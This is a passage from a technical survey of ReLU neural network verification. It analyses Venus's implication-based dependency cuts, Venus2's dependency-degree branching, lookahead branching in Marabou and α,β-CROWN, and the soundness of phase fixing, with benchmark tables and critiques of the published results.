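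Venus therefore gains most from the implications it finds after the search has started. Botoeva and colleagues argue that few implications exist at the beginning, because most neurons are still unstable and a single neuron rarely decides the phase of another. By Lemma 3, i can make j active only if i alone accounts for the whole negative part of j's range, and in a wide layer hundreds of neurons contribute to that part.

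Consider a neuron g = 0.15 − 0.1·(V₁ + … + V₁₀), where V₁ to V₁₀ are the outputs of unstable neurons v₁ to v₁₀ and each lies between 0 and 1. The bounds of g are −0.85 and 0.15. Making one of the ten neurons inactive raises the lower bound only to −0.75, so no single neuron forces g to be active. After the search has made v₁ to v₈ inactive, the lower bound is −0.05. Making either v₉ or v₁₀ inactive would then raise it to 0.05, which forces g to be active.

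### Cuts that hold in the whole search tree

The implication "v₉ inactive forces g active" holds only where v₁ to v₈ are inactive. For example, if the other nine outputs are all 1, g is −0.75 even though v₉ is inactive, so Venus can't simply add 1 − r_g ≤ r₉ to the MILP.

A solver could in principle apply such a cut to only one part of the search tree, but Gurobi doesn't offer this. In *Cut callback*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, a user reports that Gurobi declared a feasible model infeasible after the user added cuts. A Gurobi employee suggested that numerical trouble might be the cause, but added that such cuts must be valid globally. Gurobi's *Modifying Solver Behavior* warns that a cut that removes a genuine solution will probably lead to a wrong answer.

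Botoeva and colleagues solve this by writing the circumstances into the cut. Let h be the set of phases that the search has fixed so far. For a neuron i and a phase z, let γᵢ(z) be 0 if i is in phase z and 1 if it isn't. So γᵢ(inactive) = rᵢ and γᵢ(active) = 1 − rᵢ. If Venus finds under h that phase z of i forces phase z′ of j, it adds the dependency cut

γⱼ(z′) ≤ Σ rₖ over the neurons inactive in h + Σ (1 − rₖ) over the neurons active in h + γᵢ(z).

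For g, this gives 1 − r_g ≤ (r₁ + … + r₈) + r₉. When h is empty, the sums are zero, and the two implications on the running network become r_b ≤ r_a and r_b + r_c ≥ 1, which Planet could also learn as clauses.

Theorem 1 of the Venus paper establishes that the cut is correct everywhere. Take any complete assignment of phases:

- If it agrees with h, both sums are 0. The cut reduces to γⱼ(z′) ≤ γᵢ(z), so if i is in phase z, then j must be in phase z′. This is exactly the implication.
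- If it differs from h in at least one phase, the sums add up to at least 1. The left side is never more than 1, so the cut holds whatever i and j do.

The extra terms weaken the cut in the linear relaxation, where the r variables can take fractional values. If each of r₁ to r₈ is at least 0.125, the right side is at least 1 and the cut excludes nothing. Cuts that Venus finds deep in the tree therefore help little elsewhere in the tree. Long conflict clauses help little for the same reason.

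The same kind of cut can also express the implication that Lemma 2 does not cover. When recomputed bounds fix a neuron j under h alone, we can drop the term γᵢ(z). If h contains only "p inactive", this gives r_t ≤ r_p. Botoeva and colleagues define their cuts only for pairs of neurons, but their proof works for this case without change.

### The algorithm and its cost

Gurobi lets a program run its own code at certain points in the search, through a mechanism called a callback. Venus uses it to obtain the phases that Gurobi has fixed so far and then performs four steps:

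1. It sets the output bounds of every neuron that h makes inactive to 0 and 0.
2. It recomputes the bounds of the neurons that are still unstable.
3. It tests pairs of unstable neurons in adjacent layers with Lemma 3 and pairs in the same layer with Lemma 1.
4. It adds a dependency cut to the MILP for each implication it finds.

The printed algorithm makes no change for the neurons that h makes active. With interval arithmetic, this loses nothing in forward propagation because the output of such a neuron still ranges from 0 to its upper bound. Tighter methods can use the information, because an active neuron's output is exactly its weighted sum. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes the version of Venus that competed, which kept the callback cuts and used symbolic interval propagation for the bounds. This version chose the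 linear relaxation of each ReLU to reduce the error in later layers.

Botoeva and colleagues give the procedure's running time as O(k·s²), where k is the number of layers and s the size of the largest one. This fits interval propagation, which uses each weight once, and Lemma 3, which needs one subtraction and one comparison per weight. It appears too low for Lemma 1, because a layer has about s²/2 pairs of neurons and bounding a neuron on a slice means adding as many as s terms. The total is then O(k·s³) if the verifier computes each slice separately. Kouvaros and Lomuscio cite the 2020 paper for a running time of O(s²) to identify a single dependency, and arrive at O(k·s⁴) for all of them.

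For a layer of 256 neurons, s² is about 65,000, s³ about 17 million and s⁴ about 4.3 billion, so the difference matters for a procedure that runs repeatedly during the search. The actual work is smaller because the tests apply only to unstable neurons, whose number falls as the search goes deeper. Each new cut also enlarges the linear programs that Gurobi solves, so Venus adds cuts in only a fraction of the callbacks.

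## Venus: the measured gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Venus takes time to derive implications and add cuts, and Gurobi could otherwise use that time for searching, so only measurements can show whether the analysis saves time overall. Botoeva and colleagues trained two image classifiers for this test. The first reads MNIST digits and has two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The second sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes and has three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons. For 100 random images from each dataset, they asked whether the predicted class could change if every pixel moved by at most a fixed radius, 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. They also ran 172 ACAS Xu queries. Every query had a limit of one hour on a four-core desktop computer.

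The Venus paper compares the tool with three other complete verifiers: the 2019 version of Marabou, Neurify and NSVerify. Neurify computes symbolic interval bounds and refines them until they settle the query. NSVerify, an earlier tool from the group that built Venus, passes a plain big-M encoding to a MILP solver, according to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

| Verifier | MNIST: solved of 100 | MNIST: total time | CIFAR-10: solved of 100 | CIFAR-10: total time | ACAS Xu: solved of 172 | ACAS Xu: total time |
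|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 | 5,953 s | 100 | 857 s | 170 | 19,643 s |
| NSVerify | 95 | 26,907 s | 100 | 6,899 s | 6 | 86,400 s |
| Neurify | 65 | 126,007 s | 76 | 87,178 s | 167 | 23,629 s |
| Marabou | 0 | 86,400 s | 0 | 86,400 s | 156 | 140,917 s |

By total time, Venus was 21 times faster than Neurify on MNIST, but almost all of this gain comes from the penalty for unsolved queries. Neurify ran out of memory on 35 images, and Botoeva and colleagues counted each as a full hour. These hours account for 126,000 seconds of Neurify's total, and the other 65 images took only about seven seconds together. On the MNIST images that Venus, NSVerify and Neurify all solved, Neurify averaged 0.11 seconds and Venus 9.10. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 images, Venus was faster, averaging 7.36 seconds to Neurify's 10.24.

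Marabou's total time for the image benchmarks is exactly 24 hours, the limit for a whole benchmark. Twenty-four queries with one-hour timeouts would use up that limit, so Marabou may never have reached most of the images.

Botoeva and colleagues switched the implication analysis off for ACAS Xu, so these results don't measure its effect. Venus relied on splitting the input set instead. It halves the range of one input at a time, choosing the input whose halving makes the largest share of neurons stable, averaged over the two halves. It stops when further halving gains too little, then passes the pieces to Gurobi.

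The comparison with NSVerify is the most informative because both verifiers use a MILP solver. Venus was 4.5 times faster on MNIST and 8 times faster on CIFAR-10. But Venus also has tighter bounds, input splitting and a stronger encoding, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the implications.

### Switching the parts on separately

For MNIST, Botoeva and colleagues ran an ablation, enabling the parts of Venus one at a time or in combination. One of these parts is the "ideal" encoding, which Anderson and colleagues published in 2019. Big-M limits a neuron's output using only the bounds on its pre-activation. The ideal encoding also uses the bounds on each input to the weighted sum.

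For the neuron c = A − B in the running network, the true output C is 0.5 when A = 0.5 and B = 0, but the relaxed big-M encoding allows values up to about 0.97. The ideal encoding includes the inequality C ≤ A, which holds because B is never negative, and this lowers the limit to 0.5. There is one such inequality for every subset of a neuron's inputs, and big-M's two upper limits correspond to the empty subset and the full one. A neuron with 512 inputs has 2⁵¹² subsets, too many to include at once, so Venus adds these inequalities as cuts during the search. Each cut tightens the relaxation of only one neuron, unlike an implication, which connects two.

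The table below gives the results of the ablation. The averages cover only the images that every setting solved. There must have been 97 of these, since that number makes the published averages consistent with the published totals. The last column is the total time minus the time for those 97 images.

| Parts enabled | Solved of 100 | Average on the 97 images | Total, all images | Time on the other three |
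|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (big-M only) | 98 | 38.15 s | 13,555 s | 9,855 s |
| Input splitting | 98 | 42.58 s | 11,410 s | 7,280 s |
| Ideal encoding | 100 | 36.02 s | 6,778 s | 3,318 s |
| Input splitting and ideal encoding | 100 | 36.75 s | 8,278 s | 4,713 s |
| Implications between layers | 99 | 30.06 s | 8,561 s | 5,645 s |
| Implications within a layer | 98 | 33.03 s | 10,427 s | 7,223 s |
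| Both kinds of implication | 98 | 25.81 s | 9,729 s | 7,226 s |
| All parts | 100 | 26.52 s | 5,953 s | 3,381 s |

On the 97 images, implications between layers reduced the average time by 21% and implications within a layer by 13%. Together they reduced it by 32%, close to what two independent savings would give. The two tests therefore seem to find largely different implications, or at least to save different work. The ideal encoding alone saved only 6%, and input splitting made the solver slower, as expected with 784 inputs.

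Adding the implications to input splitting and the ideal encoding also lowered the average time, from 36.75 to 26.52 seconds, or 28%. Botoeva and colleagues didn't test the ideal encoding with implications but without input splitting. Since splitting slowed the solver on these 97 images, that combination might have had the lowest average.

Total time gives a different ranking. The ideal encoding alone took 6,778 seconds and solved every image, while both kinds of implication took 9,729 seconds and left two images unsolved. Each unsolved image counts as one hour, so those two account for 7,200 seconds of the total. In every setting, three of the 100 images took between 49% and 74% of the total time. A different time limit would therefore change the totals a lot but hardly affect the averages.

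Even in the plain big-M setting, Venus took half as long as NSVerify, which uses the same type of encoding, probably because Venus computes tighter bounds before it calls Gurobi. So a factor of about two in its 4.5-fold speedup over NSVerify does not come from the implications or the ideal encoding.

### What one network and 100 images can support

The difference between 100 and 98 solved images is weak evidence that the ideal encoding is better at hard queries. If each of those two images had been equally likely to favour either method, both would favour the ideal encoding one time in four. Adding the within-layer implications to the others also lowered the count from 99 to 98. Extra valid cuts can't make a query harder in principle, but they slow down each linear program and can change a MILP solver's search path, so a difference of one image means little.

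The averages are more consistent, since enabling implications lowered them in every comparison. But Botoeva and colleagues published no times for individual images and no repeated runs. Both kinds of implication together saved about 1,200 seconds on the 97 images. This could be about 12 seconds on each image, which would suggest that implications help on most queries, or 20 minutes on a single image, which would suggest that they occasionally help a great deal.

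Botoeva and colleagues also varied the radius from 0.01 to 0.2 with all parts of Venus enabled, and found that verification took longest between 0.05 and 0.07. At smaller radii more ReLUs are stable from the start, and at larger radii the solver more often finds a violating input. The ablation used 0.05, where the solver has much to search and implications can save the most work, so it probably overstates the gain at smaller radii.

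Botoeva and colleagues report no ablation for CIFAR-10. Venus led the other tools by more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which they took as a sign that its advantage grows with input and model size. But the CIFAR-10 queries had one-fifth the radius of the MNIST queries, and NSVerify solved them about four times faster, so the benchmarks differ in more than size.

### How often to run the analysis

Gurobi calls Venus's code many thousands of times during a search, and Venus runs the analysis in only a fraction of these calls. On the MNIST network, a single run may test up to 262,144 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers and 261,632 pairs within a layer. Each within-layer test in the first hidden layer combines the weights of 784 pixels.

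Botoeva and colleagues measured the average time on 100 MNIST images at call rates between one callback in 200 and one in 10,000. Venus was fastest at rates between 0.014% and 0.025%, or roughly one callback in 7,000 to one in 4,000. More frequent calls took more time than the additional implications saved. Calling less often was also slower, presumably because Venus missed implications that would have shortened the search.

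This setting may not carry over to other networks, because the number of callbacks depends on search size and the time per analysis depends on layer width. Botoeva and colleagues also appear to have tuned the rate on the same images they used for the ablation, which would make the measured gains somewhat too high. They used the same parameters for CIFAR-10 without testing the rate separately.

The published results include running times but not the number of implications Venus found or the number of ReLUs these fixed. A 32% reduction in running time could come from thousands of weak cuts or from a few that each removed a large part of the search tree. Without the counts, we also can't tell whether the analysis stops helping at high rates because it finds few new implications or because too many cuts slow Gurobi down.

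### Venus after 2020

SAIL, the Imperial College London group that built Venus, entered it in the first VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The organisers didn't rank the tools that year, but SAIL reports that Venus was among the best on several benchmarks (SAIL, 2020).

The next version, Venus2, added a branching rule based on implications, which the next section explains. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* ranks it seventh of twelve tools, though it entered only three of the eight scored benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, Venus2 solved 184 of 186 queries and scored slightly higher than α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. The benchmark most like the 2020 experiment used MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer and radii of 0.03 and 0.05. On it, Venus2 proved 31 properties and found 16 violating inputs, while α,β-CROWN proved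 49 and found 21. The time limit was two to five minutes per query, compared with an hour in the 2020 experiment, which left less time for MILP solving.

Venus2 did better in an outside test on convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the extension of α,β-CROWN that takes its cuts from a MILP solver. On the oval21 benchmark of 30 properties, Venus2 proved 17, compared with 11 for the best tools of the 2021 competition and 23 for GCP-CROWN. The Venus2 code dated from July 2022, so it had a year's advantage over the 2021 entrants. On five further networks the results varied:

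| Network (200 images each) | Venus2 | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 70.5% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 47.5% | 44.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 47.5% | 46.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 33.5% | 41.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 49.0% | 50.5% | 55.5% |

The percentages are the shares of images verified. Venus2 couldn't run two larger networks in the same set. Where it verified more images than β-CROWN, it took two to five times as long per image. No test was run with the implications switched off, so the results measure Venus2 as a whole.

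Zhou and colleagues later compared BICCOS with other verifiers and listed Venus2 as proving 17 properties on oval22. But that count and the average time, 386.71 seconds, are identical to those for oval21, which uses a different sample of 30 properties. They appear to be the older oval21 results, so they can't be compared with BICCOS's 26 proven properties.

By then, verifiers that run bound propagation on graphics processors had overtaken those that use a MILP solver for the search. According to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), solving the full MILP is not competitive with α,β-CROWN on complex networks, even small ones. The paper's own method still uses a MILP solver, but with 0/1 variables for only some of the ReLUs.

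The Venus group also worked on bound propagation. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) speeds up a method that bounds a neuron by rewriting its pre-activation in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the inputs remain. After each rewriting step, the algorithm can quickly compute a bound from coarser bounds it already has. If this bound proves that the ReLU is stable, the algorithm skips the remaining steps for that neuron. The final bounds stay equally tight because a stable ReLU needs no relaxation.

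Kouvaros and colleagues tested this inside Venus on two much larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 45,000 neurons, the change reduced total time from 333 to 278 seconds at a medium perturbation size, and Venus verified all 72 queries with or without it. On ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, total time fell from 9,243 to 6,915 seconds at the smallest perturbation size. At the largest size, Venus verified none of the 50 ResNet18 queries either way. Kouvaros and colleagues didn't test the implication cuts, so the 2020 ablation remains the group's only published measurement of what those cuts contribute on their own.

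Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) does not list Venus among the 13 participating tools. The winner was again α,β-CROWN, which uses the cuts of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. It still uses a MILP solver on some smaller networks, after tightening the bounds with its own methods.

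## Splitting on the ReLU that fixes the most others

Venus passes its implications to Gurobi as cuts and lets Gurobi choose the next split. Implications can also guide that choice, because a split that fixes ten other neurons leaves easier subproblems than one that fixes none. Kouvaros and Lomuscio built Venus2 around this idea, presented in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*.

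### The dependency degree

Venus2 stores the implications in a directed graph. Each unstable ReLU has two nodes, one for each phase, and an arrow runs from one phase to another if the first forces the second. Venus2 follows the arrows from a phase to find every phase it forces, directly or through other neurons. Kouvaros and Lomuscio define a neuron's dependency degree as the number of nodes in the tree that starts at its active phase plus the number in the tree that starts at its inactive phase. Venus2 splits on the neuron with the highest degree.

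The table applies this to the running network, using the two implications from the Venus tests (an active b forces a to be active, and an inactive b forces c to be active) and their contrapositives. Each neuron's degree is 2 higher than its total because each of its two trees includes the starting node.

| Split on | Fixed if it is active | Fixed if it is inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | b inactive, c active | 2 |
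| b | a active | c active | 2 |
| c | none | a active, b active | 2 |

All three neurons tie, but splitting on b leaves one unstable neuron in each half, while splitting on a or c leaves none in one half and two in the other.

The chain of 20 neurons from the earlier section has the same problem. Each neuron, when active, forces all later ones to be active, and when inactive, forces all earlier ones to be inactive, so every neuron fixes 19 others across its two phases. Splitting on the first neuron leaves one subproblem with 1 phase pattern and another with 20, while splitting on the tenth leaves 10 and 11. This matters because Venus2 stops splitting at a preset depth. After four levels of splitting in the middle, no subproblem has more than two patterns, but after splitting on the first four neurons in order, one subproblem still has 17.

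When it reaches the preset depth, Venus2 encodes each subproblem as a MILP and solves the MILPs in parallel with Gurobi. It uses a linear equation instead of a 0/1 variable for every neuron that the splits have fixed, directly or by implication. The original Venus kept the variable and relied on Gurobi to exploit the cuts. As in Reluplex, a neuron made inactive by a split still needs the constraint that its pre-activation is at most zero, but a neuron that is inactive by implication satisfies it automatically.

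The graph can also rule out half of a split. If the tree from one phase contains both phases of some neuron, no input produces the starting phase, so Venus2 discards that phase's subproblem.

Building the graph takes a lot of computation, so Venus2 limits how often it builds one. It makes several splits from one graph and recomputes the bounds and the graph only when no remaining neuron has any dependents. It also gives the whole query to Gurobi first and starts splitting only after Gurobi has explored a set number of search nodes, between 500 and 10,000 depending on the benchmark.

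### What the degree contributes in Venus2

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested Venus2 on 186 ACAS Xu queries and 150 MNIST queries, with a 30-minute limit per query. Venus2 solved all 336, averaging 96.6 seconds. The next best tool, nnenum, solved 293 and averaged 237 seconds, counting each unsolved query as 30 minutes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio report this difference as a 145% gain. On ACAS Xu, nnenum also solved every query and was about six times faster than Venus2.

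They also switched off parts of Venus2 on the harder MNIST queries, which have a radius of 0.05. The networks have 256 ReLUs per layer. Each cell gives the number of queries solved out of 25 and the average time.

| Setting | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus2 | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 383 s | 25, 606 s |
| New graph for every split | 25, 6.6 s | 24, 472 s | 17, 1,097 s |
| Random choice of neuron | 25, 4.3 s | 23, 712 s | 18, 1,105 s |
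| Single thread | 25, 6.0 s | 24, 501 s | 21, 1,154 s |
| Venus (2020) | 25, 5.5 s | 3, 1,603 s | 3, 1,595 s |

On the six-layer network, choosing neurons by degree instead of at random raised the number of solved queries from 18 to 25. But random splitting solved 15 more than the original Venus, so most of the improvement came from other changes, such as splitting before the MILP is built. Kouvaros and Lomuscio don't specify whether the random version still fixed the dependents of each neuron it chose. If it did, the implications also contributed to the gain of 15 queries.

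Rebuilding the graph for every split kept the degrees current, but it solved one query fewer than choosing splits at random. The time spent building graphs therefore cancelled the benefit of better choices. A moderate splitting depth worked best because, according to Kouvaros and Lomuscio, deeper splits fall on neurons with few dependents. They did not publish the degrees they found on these networks or the number of neurons that each split fixed.

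### Trying a split before making it

Other verifiers choose splits without a graph of implications. BaBSR, a widely used rule, uses a simple relaxation to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the output bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the usual choice in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons, then simulates a split on each and compares the results.

The simulations usually shrink the search but take time to run. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares the two rules inside α,β-CROWN. On one CIFAR-10 network, FSB cut the average number of branches from 63,474 to 34,936 and the average time from 40.7 to 26.1 seconds. On a deeper network, it cut the branches from 1,699 to 6, but the time rose from 9.8 to 10.3 seconds.

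Both rules measure the output bound rather than count phases, and a neuron can matter a lot to that bound without fixing any others. Li and colleagues take the input for which the relaxed network violates the property most and measure how far the relaxation overestimates each neuron's output there. A neuron with bounds [−2, 18] and a pre-activation of 8 is overestimated by 1, while one with bounds [−4, 4] and a pre-activation of 0 is overestimated by 2. If both have the same influence on the output, splitting on the second removes the larger error. On the deeper network, this rule needed 8 branches and 7.1 seconds without any simulation. It was less reliable on a wide network, where it averaged 52,884 branches compared with BaBSR's 33,533.

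Davis and colleagues extend simulation to more than one level and, in Marabou, score a split by the phases it fixes. They call the method lookahead branching. At each of the top five levels of the search tree, Marabou does the following:

1. It selects ten candidate neurons using only their bounds.
2. For each candidate, it assumes each phase in turn and propagates bounds.
3. In each of the two resulting subproblems, it picks a second neuron with an existing rule, splits on that one too and propagates bounds again.
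4. It counts the neurons that have become stable, scores the candidate, and restores the solver's old state.

Below the fifth level, Marabou goes back to the existing rule.

Davis and colleagues describe a first step that selects the neurons whose phases are most undecided, but their example formula, the larger of u/l and l/u, gives higher scores to neurons whose phases are nearly decided. A neuron with bounds [−1, 1] scores −1, while one with bounds [−0.1, 2], which is nearly fixed as active, scores −0.05. Choosing the lowest scores would match their description.

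Let f⁺ be the number of neurons that a split fixes in the active half and f⁻ the number in the inactive half. The score is

f⁺·f⁻ / (f⁺ + f⁻ + 1).

A split that fixes 9 neurons in one half and 1 in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8. A split that fixes 5 in each half scores 25/11, or about 2.3. Both fix ten neurons in total, so they have the same dependency degree. In the running network, using the counts from the first table, b scores 1/3 and a and c score 0, which breaks the tie in favour of b, the balanced split.

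With two levels of splits, Marabou applies the formula at each level. If each phase of the second split fixes 6 neurons when the candidate is active and 4 when it is inactive, the candidate's active phase scores 36/13 ≈ 2.8 and its inactive phase scores 16/9 ≈ 1.8. The candidate's score is then 2.8 × 1.8 / (2.8 + 1.8 + 1), or about 0.9.

Because the formula multiplies the two counts, a split that fixes 20 neurons in one half and none in the other scores 0, the same as a split that fixes nothing. The implications that Venus finds between layers often produce such one-sided splits, since only an inactive neuron can force a phase in the next layer.

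Simulation can detect implications that the graph in Venus2 misses, though. In the four-neuron example used earlier to refute Venus's Lemma 2, an inactive p forces t, two layers later, to be inactive, but no chain of arrows in the graph connects them. A verifier that simulates the split on p finds this from the bounds of t. Simulation also detects neurons that become stable only through the combined effect of several others.

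### Results in Marabou and α,β-CROWN

Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou on three groups of benchmarks, with 30 minutes per query. NAP queries cover large input regions defined by activation patterns, and NN4Sys queries use networks from computer systems. The existing rules were BaBSR and pseudo-impact, a Marabou rule that estimates how much a split reduces the total violation of the ReLU constraints. The table gives the number of solved queries.

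| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The "up to 57%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the rise from 30 to 47 on NAP. On MNIST, lookahead solved 19 more of the 2,000 queries with BaBSR and 10 more with pseudo-impact, but it solved fewer in two of the eight comparisons.

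The NAP result also depends on the settings. Lookahead solved 47 queries when the parameter that Davis and colleagues call lookahead depth was set to 5, but only 36 when it was 4 or 6, and 45 when it was 10. These jumps suggest that about ten queries are sensitive to small changes in the search. Lookahead still solved more than BaBSR's 30 at every setting, so the gain is probably real, but 47 is the best of these results. Their setup gives a lookahead depth of 2 for the same results, so the parameter may instead be the number of tree levels on which Marabou uses lookahead.

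Lookahead's simulations take a similar amount of time on easy and hard queries, so lookahead helps only on the hard ones. An easy NAP query took 0.22 seconds with the existing rule and 2.48 seconds with lookahead, including 2.17 seconds of simulations. On a hard NN4Sys query, lookahead cut the time from 538 seconds to 66, including 7 seconds of simulations.

In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues scored splits by bound improvement instead of by fixed phases. Lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 queries, only two more than FSB. On UNSAT queries that needed branch and bound, it reduced the average time by 8% to 22%, depending on the network. These results support looking further ahead but don't test scoring by fixed phases.

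### A bound that holds in both phases

A verifier can also keep bounds from the simulations without committing to a split. When it simulates both phases of one neuron, the smaller of the two lower bounds it finds for another neuron holds on every input, and so does the larger of the two upper bounds. On the running network, c is at least 0 with b inactive and at least 0.2 with b active, so c is active on every input and the verifier can remove its ReLU. Together with the implication from b to a, this leaves three possible phase patterns for a, b and c, while the two implications from the Venus tests leave four.

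Plain interval arithmetic can't establish the second half of this argument. With b active, it gives only c ≥ −0.9, or c ≥ −0.7 if we also propagate b ≥ 0 backwards.

When a verifier combines the bounds from the two phases of one neuron, it must take the looser bound. It can then take the tightest of these combined bounds across several candidates, because each one holds on every input. Davis and colleagues state this correctly in their theorem and algorithm, but their proof sketch takes the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound across the two phases. In the example, that would give c ≥ 0.2, which is false at x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −1, where c is 0. Bounds that a simulation finds below the root of the search tree hold only under the splits above them.

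To measure what this deduction contributes, Davis and colleagues ran Marabou with BaBSR and lookahead, with phase fixing on and off.

| Setting | NAP: solved | NAP: average time | NN4Sys: solved | NN4Sys: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR alone | 30 | 29.0 s | 80 | 127.1 s |
| Lookahead without phase fixing | 47 | 3.3 s | 80 | 147.6 s |
| Lookahead with phase fixing | 47 | 3.7 s | 80 | 114.9 s |

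On NAP, phase fixing didn't change the number of solved queries, so the whole gain there came from better splits. On NN4Sys, lookahead was slower than BaBSR alone without phase fixing and slightly faster with it. The number of solved queries was 80 in each case. Davis and colleagues don't report how many phases were fixed or any repeated runs, so we can't tell whether the 33 seconds come from many queries or from a few hard ones.

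### The soundness dispute

Davis and colleagues left phase fixing out of α,β-CROWN because they considered it unsound there, meaning that it could lead the verifier to accept a false proof. They reasoned that bounds from CROWN or α-CROWN can become looser after a split. This is true, but it doesn't make the deduction unsound.

The looseness comes from how CROWN approximates an unstable ReLU from below. The output max(0, p) is at least 0 and at least the pre-activation p, so both are valid lower limits. Any weighted average of valid lower limits is also valid, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) points out, so the lower limit can be α·p for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise, as *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) describes. α-CROWN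 instead searches for the slope that gives the best final bound, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

A tighter bound on p can change CROWN's slope from 0 to 1. Suppose an input x lies in [−2, 1.5] and a neuron is w = ReLU(x) + 0.5. Since 1.5 is smaller than 2, CROWN uses slope 0 and finds that w is at least 0.5, so w is active. If the verifier then splits on another neuron, x + 1, the active half has x in [−1, 1.5] and the slope becomes 1. The lower bound on w is now x + 0.5, whose minimum is −0.5. In the inactive half, x is at most −1, so ReLU(x) is 0 and w is exactly 0.5. Combining the halves gives a lower bound of −0.5, worse than the 0.5 known before the split.

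The new bound is still true, since w is never below −0.5. A verifier that replaced the old bound with it would lose precision but would not prove anything false. If the combined lower bound is at least 0, the neuron is active, however loose the method that computed the bound. Looser bounds therefore make the deduction succeed less often, but it stays correct. However, the part of Davis and colleagues' theorem that says the combined bounds are never looser than the old ones no longer holds. A verifier can restore this property by keeping the tighter of the old and new bounds, here 0.5.

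The slope also determines whether the deduction works on the running example. The table gives the lower bounds on c for each phase of b.

| Method | b inactive | b active | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, with backward reasoning | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| CROWN's slope rule | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Best slope for each phase | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Neuron a has bounds [−0.9, 2], so CROWN uses slope 1. This slope works when b is active, because x₂ cancels. When b is inactive, CROWN replaces ReLU(a) with a, which can be as low as −0.9, although intervals show that c is at least 0. Intervals fail only when b is active, so a verifier that keeps the better of the two bounds in each half fixes c without optimizing the slope.

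Davis and Wu, who cowrote the earlier paper, used the deduction with α-CROWN later in the same month. They prove that the combined bounds, which they call the hull, hold without assuming either phase, whatever sound method computes them. In α,β-CROWN, they compute the bounds for each phase with one α-CROWN pass and reuse the slopes from the initial setup. Reusing the slopes is sound because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, but it can weaken the deduction. On the running network, the best slope for the lower bound of c before any split is about 0.31. If the verifier keeps this slope when b is inactive, it proves only that c is at least −0.28, so it can't fix c.

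Davis and Wu also report how many bounds the hull tightened for each neuron whose phases they tested. In α,β-CROWN, the average was between 0.25 and 0.35 on four image benchmarks. In Marabou, it was 4.0 on ACAS Xu, 2.9 on MNIST and 0.03 on SafeNLP. One neuron can tighten the bounds of several others, so these figures are not shares of neurons. The counts also include bounds that became tighter but still straddle zero, and Davis and Wu don't report how many fixed a phase.

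## Implication graphs in Marabou and α,β-CROWN

Davis and Wu get these two-phase bounds as a by-product of testing each neuron's phases, which they do mainly to find implications. They store the implications in a graph that the verifier uses for the rest of the search. They modeled this approach on inprocessing in SAT solvers, which periodically interrupt their search to derive new clauses. PICID and BICCOS, which Davis and Wu build on, learn most of their clauses from branches that the search has already refuted, whereas an implication graph gives the verifier clauses before its first split.

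### Probing every unstable ReLU

The verifier assumes each unstable ReLU in turn is active and computes bounds for the rest of the network. It then does the same with the ReLU inactive. If the bounds under one phase contradict each other, no input produces that phase, so the ReLU has the other phase throughout the query. Davis and Wu call this a unit lemma. Otherwise the verifier looks for other ReLUs whose bounds under the assumed phase lie on one side of zero, and records an implication for each.

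The graph has the same form as the one in Venus2. An arrow and its contrapositive again make a single clause.

A query with n unstable ReLUs needs 2n of these bound computations, or probes, so each has to be fast. Marabou uses DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation, and then runs the simplex engine for at most 400 pivots to look for a contradiction. If the engine reaches the limit, Marabou treats the phase as possible. The limit can therefore cause Marabou to miss a unit lemma but not to derive a false one. α,β-CROWN uses the single α-CROWN pass described above.

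The recorded implications are correct if the bounding method is sound. Bounds computed under an assumed phase of one neuron then contain every value that the other neurons can take under that assumption. If the lower bound for neuron j is above zero, j is active for every input that produces the assumed phase.

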